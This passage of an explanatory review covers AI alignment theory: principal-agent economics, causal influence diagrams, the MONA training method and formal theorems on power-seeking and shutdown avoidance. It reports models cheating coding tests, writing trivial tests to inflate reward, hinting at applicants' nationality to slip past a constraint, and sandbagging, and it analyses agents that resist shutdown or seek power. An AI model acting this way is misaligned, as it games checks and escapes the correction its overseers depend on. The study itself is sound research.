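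Adding "do not break vases" to the reward would not solve the problem, because the boxes might hold urgent medical supplies or the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out which norms apply in a given place, as the mover does. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms outside the reward function.

Language models have since learned much about human norms from text, but they do not always apply them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models a coding task in which a test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated to pass the test in 88 per cent of episodes. Some called the tests "the source of truth", or decided that the rule against cheating covered only normal cases. When the researchers added one sentence saying which instruction took priority, no model cheated in any of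 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

This result came without a higher penalty or a better monitor, which suggests that some violations come from gaps in the instructions. But the researchers knew about this gap because they had created it. In cases they fail to foresee, developers need models to follow the specification without being told to, as two Claude models did.

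### Does the economics apply to advanced AI?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this literature to argue against fears of an AI catastrophe. He is responding to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that AI systems will pursue goals that are easy to measure and gradually gain influence at human expense. Hanson treats this worry as a claim about agency rents, the extra benefits agents get because principals cannot see everything the agents know and do.

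Hanson thinks it plausible that these rents, and the losses from imperfect delegation, grow roughly in proportion to the size of the activity. If a project worth 100 loses 10, one worth 1,000 would lose about 100, and the principal would keep 900 instead of 90. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses, so Hanson thinks they don't support the idea that smarter agents are more dangerous. On this view, a twelve-year-old monarch would probably gain from more capable advisers. Hanson concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

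Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and found little evidence for or against the scenario. They asked Christiano, who did not think it required unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years and later use the influence they gained against people. Principal-agent models estimate the size of the rents but do not cover what agents do with them.

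The agents in these models may be perfectly rational, but the principal is usually at least as rational. Carlier and Davidson searched for exceptions and consulted contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. This kind of accident cannot occur in a model that assumes the principal knows about the catalyst from the start.

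Hanson replied that ordinary agency relationships are full of actions the principal did not foresee, and that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. Carlier and Davidson answered that adding an unforeseen harmful action to a model leads directly to a bad outcome, so researchers learn little from the model. Hanson responded that the supply and demand model is also simple, but useful. But the main disagreement about such accidents is whether developers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model that assumes an answer cannot settle that.

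Stuart Armstrong objects in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. He thinks losses in the economic models stay modest only because institutions or rivals stop agents from abusing their position. He would not count on those institutions or rivals to restrain powerful AI systems. Carlier and Davidson accept that most of the models assume enforceable contracts. They consider the assumption plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They also expect people to stop using AI systems that they cannot hold to a contract, although this would help only if people noticed the problem in time.

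One reader of their review argued that enforcement is a side issue because people direct an AI by setting its motivations, not by signing a legal contract with it. But in Baum's model, developers control the rewards completely and still cannot penalise a violation that the monitor misses.

Some recent work tries to adapt the economics to AI instead of borrowing its conclusions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that principal-agent theory was built for problems of hidden information and conflicting aims, including those that arise when one AI delegates to another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory for cases where the principal knows neither the preferences nor the abilities of the AI agents.

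Their theory relies on the fact that an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A model that can solve a hard problem may fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that lacks the ability cannot produce a correct answer. A principal designing a test of ability therefore has to ensure that strong agents do not gain by posing as weak ones, but does not have to worry about weak agents posing as strong.

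## Causal influence diagrams that show an agent's incentives

In the contract models, working out whether an agent benefits from breaking a rule requires numbers for the gain, the penalty and the chance of detection. Designers often lack these numbers, but they usually know which parts of their system affect which others. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed in *Agent Incentives* that this knowledge can be enough to rule out an incentive. They used causal influence diagrams, which map the causal links between an agent's decision, its environment and its goal.

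### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximise, and circles, called chance nodes, for all other relevant variables.

In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is a decision, while rain and getting wet are chance nodes. An arrow from rain to getting wet means rain directly influences whether the walker gets wet. The decision also has an arrow to getting wet, which in turn has an arrow to utility. Another arrow runs directly from the decision to utility, because carrying an umbrella is a nuisance. Arrows into a decision, often dotted, show what the agent observes before it chooses. If the walker knows whether it will rain, a dotted arrow runs from rain to the decision.

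The diagram doesn't show how strong each influence is. To calculate expected utility, a modeller has to give each chance and utility node a function that calculates the node's value from the nodes that point to it and some randomness. Many sets of functions fit the same diagram.

### Four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have.

| Concept | X has it if |
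|---|---|
| Value of information | the agent could do better by observing X before deciding |
| Response incentive | every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in X |
| Value of control | the agent could do better if it could set X itself |
| Instrumental control incentive | the agent's decision can affect its utility by influencing X |

The umbrella program averages 5 without a forecast and 7 with a perfect one, so rain has value of information. Once the program has the forecast, its best choice depends on whether rain is coming, so rain has a response incentive. If the program could keep every day dry, it would leave the umbrella behind and get 10, so rain has value of control. But taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so the program has no instrumental control incentive on rain, though it can have one on getting wet.

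Value of information and value of control, two older ideas from decision analysis, overstate what drives an agent when used on their own. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program had no way to cause it. A pilot would likewise gain from knowing the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair.

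Response incentives can reveal unfairness that value of information misses. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects later grades, and gender has no effect on grades. Race is not an input to the model, and it has no value of information because adding it would not improve predictions that already use the school. Race does have a response incentive, because a student of another race might have gone to another school and received a different prediction.

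If the university removes the school from the model's inputs, the response incentive on race disappears. But race now has value of information, so the model would use any new input that correlated with it.

Each concept has a test that needs only the diagram. For an instrumental control incentive, the test is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues prove that without such a path, no choice of functions can produce the incentive. If there is such a path, some choice of functions does produce it, though the real system may not have those functions, so the test can rule out the incentive but not confirm it.

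### A recommender that changes what people like

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses which posts to show a user and aims for as many clicks as possible. Its diagram has these nodes and arrows.

| Node | Type | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Chance | Model of opinions, influenced opinions |
| Model of opinions | Chance | Posts to show (dotted) |
| Posts to show | Decision | Influenced opinions, clicks |
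| Influenced opinions | Chance | Clicks |
| Clicks | Utility | None |

One path runs from posts to influenced opinions to clicks, so the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions. It has no such incentive on the original opinions, because no arrow leads from the decision to them.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) criticises this approach, and one of the post's readers supplied a numerical example. The recommender lines up five links, and the user leaves at the first one they do not click. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on the first panda post with probability 0.4. Reading a panda post makes the user so fond of pandas that they click on every later one.

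Five cat posts yield 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts yield 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, so the recommender does best by showing pandas.

The formal definition of the incentive isolates the part of this gain that comes through opinions. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

$$E[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E[U \mid o]$$

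where o is what the agent observes, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d while the actual decision stayed in place. Here the actual decision is to show pandas and d is to show cats. If the user saw panda posts but never grew fond of pandas, the average would be 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024, or about 0.66. Since 0.66 differs from 2, the incentive exists.

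Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender instead for clicks predicted from a separate model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path through influenced opinions to the utility node. Pandas now score 0.66 and cats 0.97, so the recommender shows cats. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the user.

This works only if the predictor leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that users saw individually. The reader who gave the panda example replied that this would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

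*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions the diagram itself. Companies commonly train click predictors on past data, which includes users whose opinions the recommender has already changed. If many of these users had read panda posts, the predictor would overestimate how likely a new user is to click on them. The recommender's behaviour would then depend on how people react to its posts, but the diagram would look the same.

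Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust the graphical test only when how each part works, other than the agent's decisions, does not depend on how any other part works. A click predictor trained on users' reactions breaks this condition.

### Influence without an incentive

The redesigned recommender can influence people's opinions even without an incentive to do so. Its diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, and if it has only inflammatory posts to choose from, it will inflame people whichever ones it picks. Armstrong and Gorman objected that the counterfactual design could therefore fail at its purpose. One of the researchers behind the diagrams agreed that opinions were not safe from side effects. The group had already renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that the concept covers only influence that serves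 the agent's goal.

Armstrong and Gorman thought the term "side effect" understated the danger. If opinions and clicks are correlated, an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating opinions on purpose. For example, the posts that most interest a user today might also be the ones that would radicalise them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take up this problem in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the environment delicate if designers cannot easily write a reward for it and deliberate action could easily damage it. Political beliefs are one example. The designers then train the agent on only those effects of its action that bypass the delicate part:

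$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here a is the action being evaluated, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value the delicate part Z would have had under a default action. Designers can estimate that value by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a natural rate of change, or freezing Z at its current value. The recommender with a model of original opinions freezes Z.

In a small test environment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

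The agent still adapts to changes it did not seek. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. A penalty for pushing would also have worked here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write the right penalty.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also simulated recommenders serving ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the state is also stable, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to do harm. The researchers know of no general way to prove this stability.

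### Games with several agents

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, extend the diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes, and call the result a causal game. In one example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and an automated system decides whether to hire them. The system observes the worker's education but not their temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision.

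A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. If half of all workers are hard-working, one Nash equilibrium is for everyone to go to university and for the firm to hire only graduates.

If a regulator makes the firm hire every applicant, workers who learn of the requirement before choosing whether to go to university will skip it. Those who learn too late will already have paid for a degree they did not need. An ordinary diagram does not distinguish between these cases. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a node for each agent's decision rule, with arrows from whatever that rule depends on. A modeller can then ask what happens if the agents know about a change in advance and if they do not.

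*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the framework to study taxes and rewards, and how one agent can gain by committing to a policy before the game begins.

### Which parts of a system are agents?

To draw any of these diagrams, a modeller has to decide which nodes are decisions. Kenton and colleagues offer an experimental test based on defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

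"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice to find cheese. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so a mouse that chooses right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will choose left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

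A thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues usually count a reinforcement learning system as an agent during training, but not the fixed policy that training produces.

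Mistakes at this step can hide an incentive. Paul Christiano raised the example of a common design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its goal, the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive on the reward, even though the whole system plainly acts to increase it.

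Kenton and colleagues reply that their procedure would identify two agents, so the test for a single agent would not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive. However, their procedure mistakenly labels the human and the assistant in an assistance game as a single agent, because the two have the same utility.

### Language-model agents

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used the diagrams to design a training method for language-model agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the current reward and all the rewards that follow, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. MONA strengthens an action using only

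$$r^{I} + r^{A}$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later states and rewards have no arrow to this sum, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off several steps ahead. It can still gain by making the overseer think too well of its current action.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored with those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass, so its measured reward was high even though separate tests showed that the code was bad. Training with MONA produced better code and a lower measured reward. Models tried writing overly simple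 tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

Another experiment shows how easily designers can reopen a path. A model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. Under ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA prevented this. The hints came back when the researchers calculated the overseer's approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring the outcome. Approval now depended on the loan decision, so a path ran from the summary through that decision to the reward.

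The diagrams have other uses with language models. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has an agent draw a diagram of its task, use it to guide its actions and revise it as it learns more. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to define the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

### From an incentive to behaviour

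Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that it is poorly suited to causal links that change over time. The modeller also has to know what the links are. They reply that many links follow from the designers' own choices, such as what they reward, but this helps less with links that depend on how people behave, as the dispute over the click predictor shows.

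The definitions also assume that the agent acts optimally. Carey and colleagues write that incentives predict behaviour "imperfectly", assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it. A recommender that never learned that panda posts change people's tastes would show cats, even if the diagram has a path through opinions. A system may also seek something other than its reward, as some researchers argue trained systems do, and then the modeller has put the wrong thing in the utility node. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model could still cheat because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

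Researchers therefore have to test whether models act on the incentives they face. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places agents in workspaces where the files and blocked routes, rather than the prompt, make a shortcut tempting. Each task has two versions that permit the same action, but the action helps complete the task in only one. If agents take the action more often in that version, its usefulness is a likely reason.

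*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared frontier models across six tasks and found that stating an incentive in the prompt had little effect. Incentives did change the models' behavior in bargaining and committee tasks, where they were part of the task's structure. A sentence about a bonus adds no path from the model's action to a payoff, so a model that ignores the sentence may still respond to a real incentive.

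## Power-seeking theorems about what most goals have in common

Modellers can read an agent's incentives off a causal influence diagram only if they know the agent's goal, which may be unknown for a future AI. Some researchers therefore look for behaviour that would serve most of the goals an agent could have.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. In 2012, Nick Bostrom listed instrumental goals that would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Clark (2026) quotes both arguments in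 *The Veto Variable* and stresses that neither requires the agent to dislike people.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are often called "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would seek power. The strongest is that they would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

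Each step needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he is not going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

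### One end state or three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of what behaviour is optimal for most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. The environment has a finite set of states, and each action leads from one state to another with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximises the discounted total.

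Suppose an agent can go left to an end state A, which represents shutdown, or right to a junction where it chooses between end states B, C and D. It stays in whichever end state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so the junction's reward doesn't matter. If the modeller draws the four end states' rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right, and so avoiding shutdown, is therefore optimal with probability 3/4.

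Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the value an agent could attain from it, averaged over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total the agent can earn from s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

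The argument also holds without independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 8, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the states A, B, C and D in 24 ways, and Turner and colleagues call the set of all 24 assignments an orbit. The largest reward belongs to A in 6 of the assignments and to B, C or D in the other 18.

In their theorems, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it over the alternative as the reverse. They prove that this holds when the options after the action contain a copy of the options after the alternative, so that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. In the example, swapping the labels A and B is enough.

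Environments with an off switch often have this structure, because modellers usually represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent could settle in other states instead, for most reward functions a policy that maximises average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single end state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others reachable.

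An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, an action that leads to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3, because going to that state is a detour for most reward functions. Otherwise, the optimal action leads to a state with power 2/3.

The power-seeking theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but have not proved this. They say they do not yet understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents.

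### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. It applies to any procedure that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if shuffling the setting can redirect it from the first set to the second.

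Suppose every setting that leads to outcome set A can be shuffled in n ways into settings that lead to set B, and that no two of these shuffles ever produce the same setting. Then in every orbit

$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\} \ \ge\ n \times \#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}$$

In the example with four end states, swapping A's reward with B's, C's or D's gives n = 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6. The theorem also applies to procedures that do their task badly. For example, a program that always picks the end state with the lowest reward also goes right in 18 of the 24 cases. But the theorem does not apply to a program that goes left regardless of its reward function, because that program is not retargetable.

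The result also depends on whether rewards are attached to moves or to outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose four are fatal. If rewards are attached to moves, at least four times as many settings favour a fatal move as favour the safe one. If rewards are attached to outcomes, most settings favour staying alive, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

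Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the game's items can make it leave. A better explorer can reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values makes it leave. They suggest that the agents of 2022 were safe to train because they could not learn long, complex plans, and that this would change as training improved. They present this extension of the argument from video games to real-world agents as speculation.

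### Goals that fit the training

Both papers use a reward function to represent what the agent wants. Turner has since called this a mistake, because a trained agent need not be seeking its reward. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he rates the retargetability results higher because they might apply to realistic agents. He still thinks they are informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes.

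In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so going to the end was optimal whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

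Training constrains a goal only in the states the agent visited. If a reward function is consistent with training, so is any other made by shuffling its rewards among unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar apply the retargetability theorem to these shuffles.

Their agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can collect the reward of the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 10, another state has a reward of 4, and repeated visits to that other state are worth twice its reward after discounting. Shutting down is then worth 10 and carrying on is worth 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 4 and carrying on is worth 20, so the agent carries on.

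With n such states, at least n goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to accept shutdown. The share of goals that lead it to avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n+1), or 80 per cent when n is four. As the agent gives more weight to the future, more states become worth returning to, so n rises.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this share. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal in the training-compatible set must be equally likely to be the one it learns. The agent must also value the future highly and be unable to return to any state it saw in training. Rewards cannot be negative, because otherwise an agent in an unpleasant environment might shut down to avoid further losses. Clark points out that the result comes from analysis, not from an experiment on trained systems.

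The assumption that goals are drawn at random matters most, because it turns a count of possible goals into a prediction about a particular agent. Developers do not choose goals at random, and training may favour some compatible goals over others.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad criticizes an argument by Carlsmith that has six premises. The first two are that, by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The fourth and fifth are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and that this problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

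Thorstad notes that critics could dispute whether such agents are feasible, whether full disempowerment would follow, or whether it would be catastrophic. He focuses on the claims that alignment is difficult and that agents will seek power, because the usual defences of both rely on instrumental convergence. Those defences need the strongest version of that thesis, in which agents seek catastrophic amounts of power, to support the rest of Carlsmith's argument.

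One informal defence is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably seek that much power. Thorstad replies that the first claim is plausible only if "misaligned" is defined very broadly. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it is no threat. The argument works only if the agents give human disempowerment far too little weight, or want something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh disempowerment.

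The known failures come mostly from simple systems. An agent rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and one trained to open chests collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects language models to avoid such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

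That answer is evidence of what the model understands, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would act. Baum's analysis of reward showed how an agent could explain a rule correctly and still break it during a task. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known failure comes close to the scale the argument requires. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the risk seriously but accept a similar point about degree. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

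Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it supports the wrong premise of Carlsmith's argument. The theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them. Carlsmith must also explain why the AI would try. Power in the theorem is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might want that ability in order to save whales. Keeping options open also doesn't clearly favour disempowering people. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering them might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

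The second objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the earlier example, replacing A with ten sheep-counting states raises the chance that going left is optimal from 1/4 to 10/13, if the modeller draws each state's reward independently. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland.

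That may seem absurd, presumably because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But if all ten states share one reward, the chance falls back to 1/4. The probability therefore depends on which states the agent values separately, which the theorem takes as given. A defender could reply that real-world states are not arbitrary, but would then need evidence about what the agent cares about.

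Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling an agent's goals tells us little about the actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same would be true of an AI with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data.

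This objection also applies to the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's model, but it does not show that training will produce good goals. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, while warning that it may be hard to find one that does not favour harmful power-seeking. We cannot determine by counting goals whether training selects for them as reliably as a human upbringing does, because that depends on how training works.

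### Gallow's random desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. His agent, Sia, gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Anyone predicting her behaviour expects the same number, on average, for every world, and thinks a number above that average is as likely as one equally far below it. Knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help them predict how much she likes any other.

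Gallow proves that if Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. She is therefore as likely to prefer shutting down as carrying on with a fixed plan. The 3/4 probability in the earlier example arises only because going right leads to a further choice.

With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so a gamble is less likely than a certain outcome to be the best or worst option. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of the three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so the bias is mild. He points out that survival may leave more to chance than shutdown, since a novel and disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict.

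When an agent makes a sequence of choices, he finds two further biases, one towards keeping its desires unchanged and one towards options that offer more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

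Much of the difference from Turner and colleagues comes from what the agent can care about. Gallow's worlds include the choice that brought them about, so Sia can have preferences about the choice itself. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, she may dislike interrupting her calculations to take over the world, even if that would give her more computers. In Turner and colleagues' Markov decision processes, reward depends only on the current state, so the agent's history matters only if the modeller builds it into the states.

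Clark responds that an agent whose goal depends on its continued operation has a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever the distribution of possible goals. But Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He looks for the most general true version of the thesis. His agents maximise expected utility in finite decision trees, and he does not assume that they add up rewards over time. Their utility functions can be drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

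He then considers an agent choosing between two branches, one of which offers more power. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose that branch as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is certain to.

Power here means the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Convergence is strict if one branch offers every lottery the other does and more. It is absolute if the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might. Tarsney can guarantee only weak convergence if the larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one but not the smaller one itself.

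Many pairs of options cannot be ranked in any of these ways. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. On the other branch, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with probability 1/6 each.

| | Branch that rules out one outcome | Branch that favours one outcome |
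|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the outcome it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one it likes. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. A modeller has to know something about the agents' goals to predict which kind of power they will prefer.

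The formal results therefore support different conclusions about different agents:

| Result | Goals considered | Environment | Agent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Every shuffle of a reward function, counted equally | Finite and fully observed, with one set of options containing a copy of another | Optimal | At least as many shuffles favour the larger set |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Every permitted shuffle of a setting | One in which shuffling can redirect the agent in n ways | Any retargetable procedure | At least n times as many settings favour the larger set |
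| Krakovna and Kramar | Goals that fit the training, all equally likely | New states, cut off from those seen in training | Optimal for a learned goal | At least n/(n+1) of goals avoid shutdown |
| Gallow | Independent desires with the same average | Single and sequential decisions | Ideally rational | Biases towards certainty, stable desires and later choices |
| Tarsney | Any distribution that treats outcomes alike and rules none out | Finite decision trees | Maximises expected utility | More power is favoured where options can be ranked |

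### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most informative when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than this. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so the difficulty of ranking options by power matters less.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose gaining absolute power would bring the agent's best possible outcome, valued at 1, and failing would bring its worst, valued at 0. If the agent can expect 0.6 without seeking power, it should accept up to a 40 per cent chance of failure. If it can expect 0.95, the limit falls to 5 per cent. Giving an AI good prospects within human institutions could therefore weaken its incentive to seize power, even if its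 goals stayed the same.

Tarsney thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what AI systems will do in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody has a realistic chance of near-absolute power and seeking it has serious drawbacks. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, and then no amount of power would be certain to tempt it.

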